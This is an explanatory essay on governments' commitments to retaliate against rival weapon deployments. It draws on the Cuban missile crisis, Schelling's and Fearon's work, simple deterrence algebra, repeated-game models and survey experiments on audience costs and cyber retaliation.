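# Commitments to retaliate as a way of regulating dangerous military technology

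## What a commitment to retaliate is and which deployments it targets

A retaliation commitment is a government's public statement that it will respond to a named act by a rival in a way that leaves the rival worse off. Governments sometimes make one when they learn that a rival may soon deploy a new kind of weapon. The government would much prefer never to carry out its commitment. If the rival believes the statement and would rather give up the weapon than face the response, it does not deploy the weapon, and the two sides settle the matter without a treaty or a war.

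President John F. Kennedy tried this in 1962, while the Soviet Union was shipping arms to Cuba. On 4 September he listed what American intelligence had found, including torpedo boats and about 3,500 Soviet technicians in Cuba or on their way there. He reported no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles, then warned, "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise" (*Statement on Cuba*, Teaching American History). Seven weeks later Kennedy announced that the missiles were there and sent the navy to surround the island.

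### Deployment and the stages around it

Deployment means putting a weapon in place ready for use. A missile is in development while engineers are designing it, in testing when a crew fires it at an empty range, deployed when it stands on a launcher within reach of its target, and in use once someone fires it at that target. Readiness comes in degrees, so a stored weapon may be a few days' work or a single component away from being deployed.

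A threat can target any of these stages. Kennedy's September warning concerned deployment, and it had already failed when he added a threat about use in his speech of 22 October. He said the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself, "requiring a full retaliatory response". In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling thought this threat was out of proportion and probably inconsistent with Kennedy's own policy of measured response, but "not entirely incredible".

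Legal rules can also depend on the stage a weapon has reached. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits "placing in orbit" any object carrying a nuclear weapon. An American intelligence assessment in Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO intelligence warns Russia may launch nuclear-armed Sputnik-S satellite in December* describes Russia as "developing" a nuclear-armed satellite, and a state that is only doing that has not yet broken the rule. Strategists use the word "dissuasion" for discouraging a rival before it has the capability. John Klein (2024), in *Deterrence and Space Warfare*, describes dissuasion as mostly non-military work that states do in peacetime. A commitment to retaliate against deployment comes later, when the weapon exists or nearly exists and its owner has not yet decided whether to put it into service.

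### Why a deployment is harder to deter than an attack

Most people take it for granted that a state will retaliate if it is attacked. A government has to work to make its threats believable beyond its own borders. Schelling remarks that no one seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, whereas some Frenchmen did doubt that American troops would defend France. It is harder still to make a threat believable when a rival has only installed a weapon, because the weapon has not yet done any harm and many onlookers will see a government that responds with force as the side that struck first.

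*A Framework of Deterrence in Space Operations*, a RAND Corporation study by Flanagan, Martin and colleagues (2023), finds that threats to retaliate for attacks on satellites and computer networks may seem disproportionate, escalatory and hard to believe, because such attacks are likely to do material and economic damage but hurt few people. A deployment does no damage at all, so the problem should be worse for threats to retaliate against deployments.

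The deploying state can also call its weapon defensive. On 11 September 1962, a week after Kennedy's warning, the Soviet government stated that the arms going to Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes". Kennedy quoted this statement in his 22 October speech (text hosted by Claremont McKenna College) and called it false. His rebuttal had some force because he had already distinguished ground-to-ground missiles from anti-aircraft missiles, which is about as clear a distinction as hardware allows. Many weapons can't be classified this clearly. For example, a satellite that can approach another satellite to repair it could also wreck it.

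A rival can assemble a weapon in secret and reveal it when it is ready, leaving the other side to accept the result or escalate. Political scientists call this a fait accompli. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, compiled data on territorial crises since 1918 and found that states gained land this way far more often than by threatening a neighbour into giving it up. Two-thirds of the land grabs were in grey areas, such as islands between two states' core territories. These figures are for land and should not be applied directly to weapons, but Altman reads the Cuban missile crisis as the same kind of contest, in which one government draws red lines and the other looks for gaps in them.

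In a second September statement (text at The American Presidency Project), Kennedy said that the growing movement of Soviet personnel into Cuba was under "our most careful surveillance" and that the new shipments posed no serious threat to the rest of the hemisphere. On 22 October he told the public that an undertaking of that size must have taken months to plan. The September warning therefore came after the decision Kennedy wanted to prevent.

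A deployment is in one respect easier to handle than an attack, because its owner can often reverse it before anyone is harmed. Schelling points out that if the forbidden act is once-for-all and deterrence fails, "there is no second chance". An act that takes time leaves room to show that the threat was real. The Soviet Union, for example, was able to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, and did so. The size of this advantage depends on the weapon, since some are hard to recall and some make their owner much harder to threaten once they are in place.

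### Punishment, denial, compellence and assurance

The usual vocabulary for such threats comes from two American scholars of the Cold War, Glenn Snyder and Schelling. Snyder distinguished two ways of discouraging an act. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, as when a state warns that it will cut off trade with any country that stations weapons in orbit. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to achieve its aim, as when a state spreads its communications over several hundred small satellites, so that a weapon able to destroy a few of them is hardly worth launching. The Royal Australian Navy (2025) traces the idea of denial to Snyder's 1960 article "Deterrence and Power", and Klein quotes its definition as "the capability to deny the other party any gains" from the move.

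Retaliation commitments work by punishment. A defender who relies on punishment accepts that it may be unable to stop the act directly, as Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, explains. That makes punishment attractive against weapons for which no defence exists, but it also means that the defender acts only after the deployment. Schelling says of reprisals that they "cannot undo the deed", though they can leave the offender with a net loss and less reason to try again. A government that has failed to prevent a deployment must therefore decide whether a better reputation next time justifies the harm it would suffer by punishing now, and its rival can anticipate the hesitation.

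Schelling coined the word compellence for using threats to make a rival stop or undo something it has already begun, as Kennedy did when he blockaded Cuba to get the missiles removed. A state that wants to deter can make its threat and wait, indefinitely if possible, but a state that wants to compel has to start something, set a deadline, and be able to stop when the other side gives way. Giving way is also harder for the target of compellence, because a government that publicly ships its missiles home has plainly submitted, while one that never installs them can say that it never meant to. The threatening state's task therefore becomes harder once the weapon is installed. It may become harder even earlier, since Schelling notes that a threat against continuing an activity already has some of the character of compellence. Kennedy's September warning had the form of a deterrent threat, but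 obeying it would have required the Soviet Union to abandon a project in progress.

Any threat also needs an assurance, which is a promise, believed by the rival, that it will not be punished if it complies. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands that he will be safe if he stops. Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that the pain has to appear to depend on the victim's behaviour, because a person who expects to suffer either way has no choice to make. He had seen this problem at home, where a vague threat that he would get angry stopped working as soon as one child told another that "Daddy's mad already".

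Not all governments draw these distinctions. Klein reports that the Chinese concept of deterrence, *weishe*, includes a large element of compellence, and that Russia's "strategic deterrence" includes coercing an adversary into conceding on Russian terms. Chinese leaders may therefore hear an American warning not to cross a line as a demand to yield, and miss the assurance that came with it.

### The four working parts

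A retaliation commitment has four parts. The trigger is the act that the threatening state will retaliate against. Detection is how that state learns that the act has happened and who did it. The response is the penalty it will then impose, which need not be military. *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska et al., 2018) quotes Snyder as writing that deterrence "does not have to depend on military force". The fourth part is the assurance the state gives to a rival that complies.

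An invented case shows how they depend on one another. Suppose Norland's banks and telephones rely on undersea cables, and its government learns that neighbouring Vesk is building devices that can lie beside a cable and cut it on command. Norland announces that it will close its ports to Vesk's ships if Vesk lays a device within fifty kilometres of a cable, and that it will keep the ports open as long as the devices stay ashore. Norland patrols the cable routes every week. Vesk earns more from the ports than it could gain from the devices, so it leaves them in the warehouse.

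Now suppose Norland had spoken only of "hostile equipment near our cables". Vesk lays repair robots that also have cutting arms. Norland's ministers argue for months about whether a repair robot is hostile, and the ports stay open. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) describes the general danger that a vaguer trigger makes a deterrent weaker.

If Norland's commitment had its exact wording back but the patrols sailed only once a year, there would be two hundred devices by the time a crew found them, and closing the ports would risk a national blackout.

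Even with exact wording and weekly patrols, the scheme fails if Norland's factories depend on parts that arrive in Vesk's ships, because Vesk can predict that angry manufacturers would get the ports reopened within a fortnight.

Failure of assurance is the easiest to overlook, because Norland's threat seems sound. The wording is exact, patrols are frequent, and Norland could withstand the effects of closing the ports. But it has already been closing them one after another in a quarrel over fishing, and its leading politicians want the rest shut for good. Vesk expects to lose the ports whatever it does, so the threat gives it no reason to forgo the devices.

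Real failures are less clear-cut. Over Cuba, the trigger was fairly clear, but the other three parts were open to doubt. American surveillance did not find the missiles until October. Kennedy's warning of "the gravest issues" committed him to no particular response, and Schelling thought the threat lacked the automatic quality that would have made it fully credible. On assurance, Kennedy's second September statement dismissed Fidel Castro's talk of an imminent American invasion, but added that if the United States found military action in Cuba necessary, Castro's Soviet weapons would not change the result. A Cuban or Soviet reader could reasonably have wondered how much safer compliance would make Cuba. A few years later, Schelling wrote only that "apparently some part of the threat was unclear or lacked credibility".

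Governments face the same problem with missiles, chemical weapons, weapons in orbit, attacks through computer networks, autonomous weapons and advanced AI, but the four parts fit some of these far better than others. A missile on a launcher is a large object in one place, while a chemical shell looks much like any other shell. Other states can track a satellite without knowing what it is for. Whoever plants code in a network hides it on purpose, an autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, and an advanced AI system may go into service with nothing for an outsider to photograph. AI also involves companies, because private developers build many of the most capable systems and make their own promises about what they will hold back. Some of these promises are merely similar, as when OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's limits on military use, according to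 Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Others bind a developer only while its rivals hold back too, so the developer penalizes a rival's deployment by ending its own restraint.

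## When a threat of retaliation outweighs the gain from deploying

In the invented case of Norland and Vesk, Vesk kept its cable-cutting devices ashore because it valued access to Norland's ports more than the devices. But Vesk could not be sure that it would lose access if it laid the devices, or that it would keep access if it didn't. A little algebra shows how much these two doubts matter.

### A single decision

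Let B be a state's gain from deploying a weapon and C its loss from retaliation, measured in the same units. Let q be the chance that the threatening state carries out its threat once it believes a deployment has happened. Let d be the chance that it detects a real deployment, and f the chance that it accuses a state that has deployed nothing.

A state that deploys gains B and suffers retaliation with probability d × q, so on average it ends up with B − dqC. A state that holds back gains nothing but still suffers retaliation with probability f × q, which leaves it with −fqC. Holding back is the better choice when −fqC is greater than B − dqC, or, after moving the retaliation terms to one side, when

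(d − f) × q × C > B.

Suppose B = 10, C = 40 and q = 0.5. If the threatening state detects 90% of real deployments and accuses an innocent rival 10% of the time, the left-hand side is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 × 40 = 16, which is more than 10, so the threat works. If detection drops to 50% and false accusations rise to 20%, the left-hand side is (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.5 × 40 = 6, which is less than 10, so the rival deploys.

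| Chance of detecting a real deployment (d) | Chance of accusing an innocent state (f) | (d − f) × q × C | Greater than B = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 16 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 | No |

The two middle rows give the same result because false accusations weaken deterrence exactly as much as missed deployments do. A state deciding whether to deploy compares its chance of being penalized if it deploys with its chance if it doesn't, and both kinds of error reduce the difference. If the two chances are equal, d equals f, the left-hand side is zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter the state. Vesk was close to this position when Norland was already closing its ports over fishing.

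A government can therefore weaken its own threat by trying to look tough. Suppose it starts acting on weaker evidence, so that it catches 95% of real deployments instead of 90%, but accuses innocent rivals 30% of the time instead of 10%. The left-hand side drops from 16 to 13. The chance of a false accusation also depends on how many other states could be guilty. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models this problem with cyberattacks in mind.

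The condition assumes that an innocent state suffers as much from retaliation as a guilty one, but an innocent state can suffer less if the penalty is reversible. Norland can reopen a port and pay compensation when it learns of its mistake, but it can't undo the bombing of a factory. If a guilty state loses 40 from retaliation and a wrongly accused one loses only 10, the threat in the third row of the table works after all. The guilty state expects to lose 18 and the innocent one 2.5, and the difference, 15.5, exceeds B. This is an argument for penalties that a government can lift, at least where the truth is likely to come out later.

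B is the gain to the state that deploys, which may have little to do with the harm to everyone else. A government will tend to scale its threat to its own fear, but a weapon that frightens its neighbours only a little may be worth a great deal to its owner. The political scientist George Downs makes this point about treaties in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998). A penalty large enough to compensate the victim may still be too small to deter a violator who gains more than the victim loses. Preventing a violation that would save a polluting state twenty million dollars takes a larger penalty than preventing one that would save it two million. C can include anything that reduces the net benefit of violating, such as a cancelled loan or the end of talks on an unrelated subject.

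Detection can also reduce B directly. Abram and Antonia Chayes, scholars of treaty compliance quoted in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), argue that a high probability of discovery lowers the expected benefit of a violation and so deters it whether or not sanctions follow. This is plausible for weapons that depend on surprise. If discovery would halve the value of the weapon in the example, the expected gain from deploying falls from 10 to 5.5 at d = 0.9. At d = 0.5 it falls to 7.5, which is still more than the 6 in the last row of the table, so the rival deploys anyway.

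All five quantities are the prospective deployer's estimates. A state with excellent satellites won't deter a rival that believes it can hide from them. No one outside the rival's government can measure B with much confidence, so the condition is better for comparing policies than for predicting whether a particular threat will work.

### Repeated decisions

Rivals usually watch each other for decades, and the penalty for deploying may simply be that the other side deploys too. The standard model for this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two states choose in each period whether to deploy. A state gets T if it deploys alone, R if both hold back, P if both deploy, and the lowest payoff if it holds back alone, where T > R > P. Within a single period, each state does better by deploying whatever the other does, although both are better off if neither deploys than if both do.

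The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to a payoff one period later. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of ten in the next period is worth nine now. Suppose each state holds back until it discovers that the other has deployed, and then deploys permanently. Game theorists call this the grim strategy.

A state that always holds back gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheater gets T for the L periods before the other side discovers the weapon, and P in every period after that, which is worth

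[T × (1 − δ^L) + P × δ^L] / (1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when R ≥ T − δ^L × (T − P), or

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is how much a cheater gains over holding back in each period it goes undiscovered, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when the other side finds out.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, δ^6 is about 0.53 and δ^7 about 0.48, so restraint is still the better choice if detection takes six periods, but not if it takes seven. Restraint is worth a total of 30, while cheating is worth 14 if the other side discovers it after one period, 28.7 after six and 30.9 after seven.

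The tolerable delay depends heavily on patience, falling from thirteen periods at δ = 0.95 to three at δ = 0.8. The discount factor also covers the chance that the relationship will not last, so a government that expects to lose power or go to war soon behaves like an impatient one. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) discusses this as "the shadow of the future". Raising the temptation T from 5 to 7 also shortens the tolerable delay, from six periods to three.

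Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, tie the length of a period to the speed of response. If a state can answer its opponent's move after a week, they would model the contest as one game per week. The choice of unit hardly changes the result. If δ is 0.9 per year, a state can tolerate a delay of about six and a half years, whether one counts in years or in months. But L has to include the time the other side needs to respond as well as the time to detect the weapon. If a state discovers a weapon in a month but takes five years to build its own, the cheater has had five years at T.

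Permanent punishment is an extreme assumption, because a government can't bind its successors for ever. Suppose instead that both sides return to restraint after a fixed number of periods. In the example, two periods of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable if discovery takes one period, but twenty-one are needed if it takes six. When detection is slow, a government therefore has to threaten a much longer punishment, which its rival has more reason to doubt.

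Downs, Rocke and Barsoom similarly found that more ambitious agreements need the threat of more punishment. They modelled two states that would each set tariffs of 100% without an agreement, with a discount factor of 0.95. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% needed a threat of two periods of punishment. Even endless punishment could not support a cut of more than 37.19%, because in their model the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit as the cuts deepen. Likewise, a threat that can uphold a ban on a weapon nobody much wants may be far too weak when a weapon promises a large advantage over a rival that holds back.

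Chayes and Chayes belong to what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, which disputes the need for punishment. Its members observe that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement, and they blame most violations on ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or social and economic change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that states choose which agreements to sign. States that sign undemanding treaties will have good records, which are little evidence of whether a demanding treaty would survive without enforcement. In a set of multilateral environmental agreements, Downs later reported a correlation of 0.74 between how much the agreements required states to change and how much enforcement they contained. That fits the argument, but it shows only that negotiators add enforcement to demanding agreements, and evidence from environmental agreements may not apply to weapons. The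 managerial school's account of violations also seems weaker for weapons, since a country may exceed a pollution limit because its factories are old, whereas stationing missiles abroad is a deliberate act.

Some rivals are not in a prisoner's dilemma. If a state would rather have both sides deploy than neither, a preference game theorists call Deadlock, then P is greater than R, the fraction is greater than 1, and no amount of patience or surveillance will make it hold back. If a state instead prefers mutual restraint even to being the only one to deploy, then R is greater than T, the fraction is negative, and it needs only confidence that the other side will hold back too. Threatening such a state may do harm by giving it a reason to doubt that the other side will.

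### Arms races under poor information

The repeated model so far has no false alarms. Downs warns that strict reciprocity works poorly when states are unsure whether a violation has happened, which he says is common in arms control. Suppose that in every period there is a one-in-ten chance that a state wrongly concludes that its rival has deployed, and then deploys for good itself. The value of holding back falls from 30 to about 20.5, because an honest state now expects the arrangement to collapse sooner or later. A cheater runs the same risk until it is actually discovered, but it has less to lose, so the tolerable delay drops from six periods to three.

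A less drastic response, such as matching whatever the rival did last, avoids ending cooperation over a single mistake. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, studied strategies of this kind in a simulated arms race. They define tacit bargaining as influencing another state's choices through actions instead of diplomatic exchanges. Their examples include imposing a retaliatory tariff and avoiding chemical weapons during a war in the hope that the enemy will do the same. A retaliation commitment is a spoken promise, but a rival that doubts it will look at what the state does, and Downs and Rocke say their theory becomes more relevant as states rely more on actions.

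In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States build 400 small single-warhead missiles and, in the meantime, temporarily cut its forces by half. It would send half its submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, mothball half its strategic bombers and pile twenty metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and make the cuts permanent if the Soviet Union did so. The plan is attractive because each step is visible and can be reversed until the Soviet Union answers.

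In the simulation, two states choose each turn how much to add to or remove from their arsenals. The cost of building rises with the square of the increase, to represent the strain of a sudden build-up on industry and politics. One state does not know whether the other will match its last move, keep building regardless, or answer a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. Downs and Rocke ran seven strategies against these three opponents and calculated which did best for each combination of probabilities. The best strategy therefore depends on how likely a state thinks each type of opponent is before it makes a gesture.

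They also gave the states a biased perception of each other's moves, and the results depend heavily on the size of that bias. They write that a larger one "makes tacit bargaining almost impossible" and that a smaller one would be "historically naive". To see why bias does so much damage, suppose, in a simpler case than theirs, that each government perceives only 80% of any cut its rival makes and matches what it perceives. A cut of 100 missiles brings a cut of 80 in reply, then 64, then 51, and the cuts keep shrinking toward zero even though both governments believe they are reciprocating fully.

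Each state in the simulation starts out building at the rate that suits it best whatever the other does, so a failed gesture cannot make the race much worse. Downs and Rocke say that starting from a lower rate would have strengthened their conclusions. A lower starting rate is more realistic for new weapons, because there is restraint to lose. Downs and Rocke's later book, *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), applies tacit bargaining to other international issues, particularly maintaining treaties.

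### When the first deployment is decisive

The condition on δ^L depends on the other side being able to punish a cheater in the repeated game after L periods by reducing its payoff from T to P. This is no longer possible if the weapon lets its owner disarm the rival or block every response the rival has threatened. The cheater then keeps receiving T, or something better, and prompt detection doesn't help because the rival can no longer respond.

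Deploying first can be worthwhile even when the weapon is not certain to succeed. In the earlier example, holding back is worth 30. Suppose that a successful first deployment is worth T = 5 in every future period, or 50 in total. If discovery takes six periods, ordinary cheating is worth 28.7, so a chance of only about 6% that the weapon proves decisive is enough to make deploying the better choice. If discovery takes one period, the chance has to exceed 44%. Fast detection therefore gives some protection against this gamble, but less when the prize is larger. If winning is worth 100 instead of 50, a 19% chance is enough even when discovery takes one period.

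The condition for a single decision fails in a similar way. A decisive weapon raises B. It also reduces q and C, because it can leave the threatening state without the means to retaliate. Announcing a larger penalty does not deter a rival that expects the threatening state to be unable to impose it.

Fear then becomes as much of a problem as greed. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, stresses that cooperating while the other side does not may bring disaster. The condition on δ^L omits the payoff to a state that holds back alone, because it compares only what a state can expect from a rival that keeps its word until it discovers cheating. But if that payoff is ruin, a government with no wish for dominance may deploy first because it is unsure of its rival. Both governments can reason this way, and each will see the other's preparations as confirmation of its suspicions.

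A threatening state can avoid losing its chance to retaliate in two ways. It can make the weapon less decisive, for example by dispersing its own forces so that enough survive to retaliate, which restores the later rounds that the repeated model needs. Or it can threaten to retaliate against testing or development instead of deployment, so that it acts while it still can.

### Attacking before the weapon is ready

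Retaliating against development instead of waiting for deployment makes false accusation a severe problem again, because development is easier to hide and easier to confuse with innocent work. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) analyses the case where the threatened response is a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival before it grows stronger.

Earlier theorists had treated large, rapid shifts in power as enough to cause preventive wars. A rising state cannot reliably promise not to use its future strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Debs and Monteiro point out that the earlier work was about shifts caused by economic growth, whereas most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. In their model, peace prevails if the rival can see that choice perfectly. The investing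 state knows that a large, rapid build-up would bring an attack before it was finished, so it does not begin. In the terms of the single decision, d is 1 and f is 0, and the rival's threat is credible because it would rather fight than accept the shift in power. A small build-up might not be worth a war, so the same threat would be hard to believe.

The peaceful result depends on that transparency. If an investment can go unnoticed, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that was not arming. They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

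Suppose a rival's weapon would do the defender 100 units of harm, and a war that reliably prevented it would do 30. The defender gains on average by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of secret arming is above 30%, so it might attack a state that is probably innocent. If better aircraft reduced the harm from the war to 10, the defender would gain on average by attacking at any chance above 10%.

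Some kinds of uncertainty make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a study of commitment problems, drops the usual assumption that governments know how power is about to shift. In its model, governments estimate future strength from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and war is still possible but less likely than earlier models predicted. The two results are compatible because a government that doubts whether a new weapon will change the balance has less reason to attack, while one that is sure the weapon matters but unsure whether its rival is building it has more.

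When a government sees a possible weapon as decisive, then, its own policy partly determines f. The threat that worked earlier had d = 0.9, f = 0.1, q = 0.5 and C = 40. If the threatening state acquires better means of attack, which raise q to 0.8 and C to 60, but also begins to attack on suspicion, which raises f to 0.8, the left-hand side falls from 16 to 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8. The rival now faces a heavier and more likely penalty for deploying, but it has less reason to hold back because it expects to be punished nearly as often if it does not deploy.

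## What makes a threat believable

In the condition for a single decision, q was the chance that a government carries out its threat once it believes a rival has deployed. The examples set q at 0.5 or 0.8, but a real rival has to estimate it. The obvious way is to ask what the threatening government would gain by retaliating once the weapon is in place.

Norland would often gain very little by carrying out its threat. Suppose closing the ports would lose Norland 20 through reduced trade and the risk of a wider conflict, and gain it 8 by making other neighbours more careful. Once Vesk has laid its devices, Norland is better off by 12 if it does nothing. Vesk can work this out, so it will put q close to zero however large the announced penalty is.

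Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, writes that a rival judging a threat can consider the interests at stake, the harm the threatening state would suffer from counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to the leader's reputation from not following through. A speech should not change a rival's mind about most of these, because every leader has a reason to exaggerate. But a public threat can change how much the leader's reputation would suffer if the threat were not carried out.

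### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon described two remedies. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls them tying hands and sinking costs.

A leader ties her hands by arranging to be worse off if she backs down. Suppose Norland's prime minister promises on television to close the ports, and would lose 15 in votes and authority if she broke the promise. She now loses 15 by doing nothing and 12 by retaliating, so she would retaliate, and Vesk should expect her to. Fearon calls this penalty an audience cost because it comes from the domestic public that watched her make the promise.

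A leader sinks costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilizing troops. The money is gone whether or not she later fights, so spending it does not alter that choice, but it can show how much she cares. Suppose Vesk does not know whether clear cables are worth 50 to Norland or only 10. If a naval build-up costing 15 would persuade Vesk to hold back, it is worth the money only to a government that values the cables at 50. Vesk can therefore infer from the build-up that it faces the more determined government.

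In Fearon's model, leaders can signal that they will fight by tying their hands with a promise that would hurt them to break, or by spending money on troops. They never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, because a promise does them no harm if the rival gives way, whereas troops cost money whatever the rival does. But tying their hands also carries a greater risk of war, because they have to fight if the rival does not give way.

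Many military preparations make a threat more believable in two ways. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilization whatever happens, and that mobilization also makes fighting more attractive by improving the state's chance of winning. In his model, bluffing becomes possible. Some weapons suit neither method well. A state can test a missile in public to show that it works, but an article in War on the Rocks notes that demonstrating a cyber weapon prompts a rival to repair the flaw the weapon depends on.

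### Whether voters punish empty threats

Tying hands works only if somebody punishes a leader who doesn't follow through. In a 1994 article, Fearon argued that democracies have an advantage because voters can remove a leader who bluffs. This is hard to test from history because a leader who expects a heavy punishment will avoid bluffing, so the punishment never happens.

Michael Tomz avoided the difficulty with a survey experiment, published in 2007 as *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He told more than a thousand American adults about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the president stayed out. In another the president threatened to push the invaders back, then did nothing when they kept going. Tomz also varied the invader's motive, its military strength and the American interests at stake, so that respondents would not fill in these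 details for themselves. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

An audience cost can only influence a rival that notices it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, therefore put 1,404 Americans in the position of the country under threat. Participants read that Country A objected to an American military base in a neighbouring state, either threatened to remove it by force or made no threat, and then took no action. Those who read about the empty threat expected the domestic approval of Country A's leader to be 28.6 points lower than those who read about no threat. The threat also made participants more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points if Country A was a democracy and 23.7 if it was a dictatorship. This difference was not statistically significant, which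 counts against Fearon's democratic advantage. However, the participants were ordinary citizens, while the people who judge real threats have intelligence services and fixed opinions of their opponents.

It is less clear what voters are punishing. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that a public that values consistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Their experiment supported this, but a 2021 replication, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), found that respondents punished only the leader who backed down. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that voters mainly punish incompetence. Most Americans did not want war with a nuclear-armed North Korea, so they would not have thought a president incompetent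 for threatening one and then backing down.

Another objection, raised by Trager in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, is that Tomz's experiment measured the political cost of backing down but did not compare it with that of going to war. In the example, Norland's prime minister retaliates because she loses 12 by doing so and would lose 15 by breaking her promise. If closing the ports also lost her 6 in votes, she would lose 18 by retaliating, so she would break her promise.

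Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that left them no way out, and voters cared more about the policy than about whether it matched an earlier speech. During the Iran hostage crisis, 52% of Americans in a December 1980 poll put the hostages' lives above the country's honour. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat. Threats also worked without public support. In 1994 Haiti's military rulers gave way to President Bill Clinton's threat of invasion, although only 31% of Americans supported invading.

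The experiments and the cases conflict less than they appear to. Voters dislike a broken threat when a researcher isolates it from everything else, but 16 points may not matter much compared with their opinion of the war itself. That opinion seems to influence decision-makers. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. A rival trying to estimate q might therefore learn more from polls about the proposed retaliation than from the wording of the threat.

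### Retaliation for cyberattacks

Those polls are discouraging in the case of cyberattacks. In a study they describe in Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans to read about an attack on the country's critical infrastructure. The attacker used a cyberattack, airstrikes or nuclear weapons, and the damage was varied separately from the method. When a cyberattack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported airstrikes in return. Support was 55% after a conventional attack with the same result and 62% after a nuclear one.

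Kreps and Schneider suggest that people find it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, because none has. The culprit is also harder to identify, and deaths from a failed water supply come days after the attack. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of the same question, says the reason is still unclear, because other researchers have found that people react similarly to cyber and conventional terrorism. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), an experiment with 2,025 Americans, found that respondents supported retaliation less when attribution was less certain, and that the size of the drop depended on whom they suspected. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, players in American war games have also been restrained, so reluctance to retaliate may not be confined to the public.

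None of these experiments covered a weapon that a rival has installed but not used. If Americans hesitate to bomb a country that has killed thousands of them in a cyberattack, they will probably hesitate more when it has only placed code in their networks. A threat of sanctions or expulsions may be easier to believe, but those measures would hurt the rival less.

### Cuba, 1962

Kennedy's September warnings came too late to deter the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had decided in the spring to send missiles to Cuba. Kennedy had given no clear warning earlier because his intelligence service thought such a deployment highly improbable. Snyder and Borghard write that he gave one on 4 September only after a Republican senator, Kenneth Keating, publicized rumours of Soviet missiles. On 13 September Kennedy added that the United States would act if Cuba acquired the means to attack it.

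When American aircraft photographed the missiles in October, Kennedy felt bound by these statements. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. Since he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would now increase the danger. General Maxwell Taylor argued that American credibility in Berlin and everywhere else depended on a response, and Kennedy agreed. Kennedy also had a speech ready in case he chose an air attack. It justified the attack partly by the need to show that the United States "means what it says".

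Sagan considers this the clearest case of a president who believed that his own threats had forced him into dangerous action. Snyder and Borghard give the threats less weight. Before the missiles became public, 70% of Americans wanted tougher measures against Cuba, although not war, so Kennedy would have been under pressure to respond even without his warnings. They add that he worried more about how he would look to the Soviet Union and American allies than about his critics at home. His remark suggests that the warnings added to this pressure, but no one can say how much.

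Kennedy then had to compel a withdrawal. His navy blockaded Cuba while his forces prepared to attack it. In return for Khrushchev removing the missiles, Kennedy promised publicly, though not in a formal agreement, that the United States would not invade Cuba, and promised secretly to take obsolete American missiles out of Turkey. The public promise supplied some of the assurance that the September warnings had lacked. Keeping the Turkish concession secret spared Kennedy political damage at home, but it also gave the public the impression that firmness alone had succeeded.

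In the Cuban missile crisis, therefore, deterrence failed and compellence then succeeded. The success is hard to credit to any single cause because Kennedy used the blockade, the threat of attack and the concessions within two weeks of each other, against an opponent who was much weaker in the Caribbean. Audience costs probably contributed little, since Snyder and Borghard find that Khrushchev seemed oblivious to Kennedy's political position at home.

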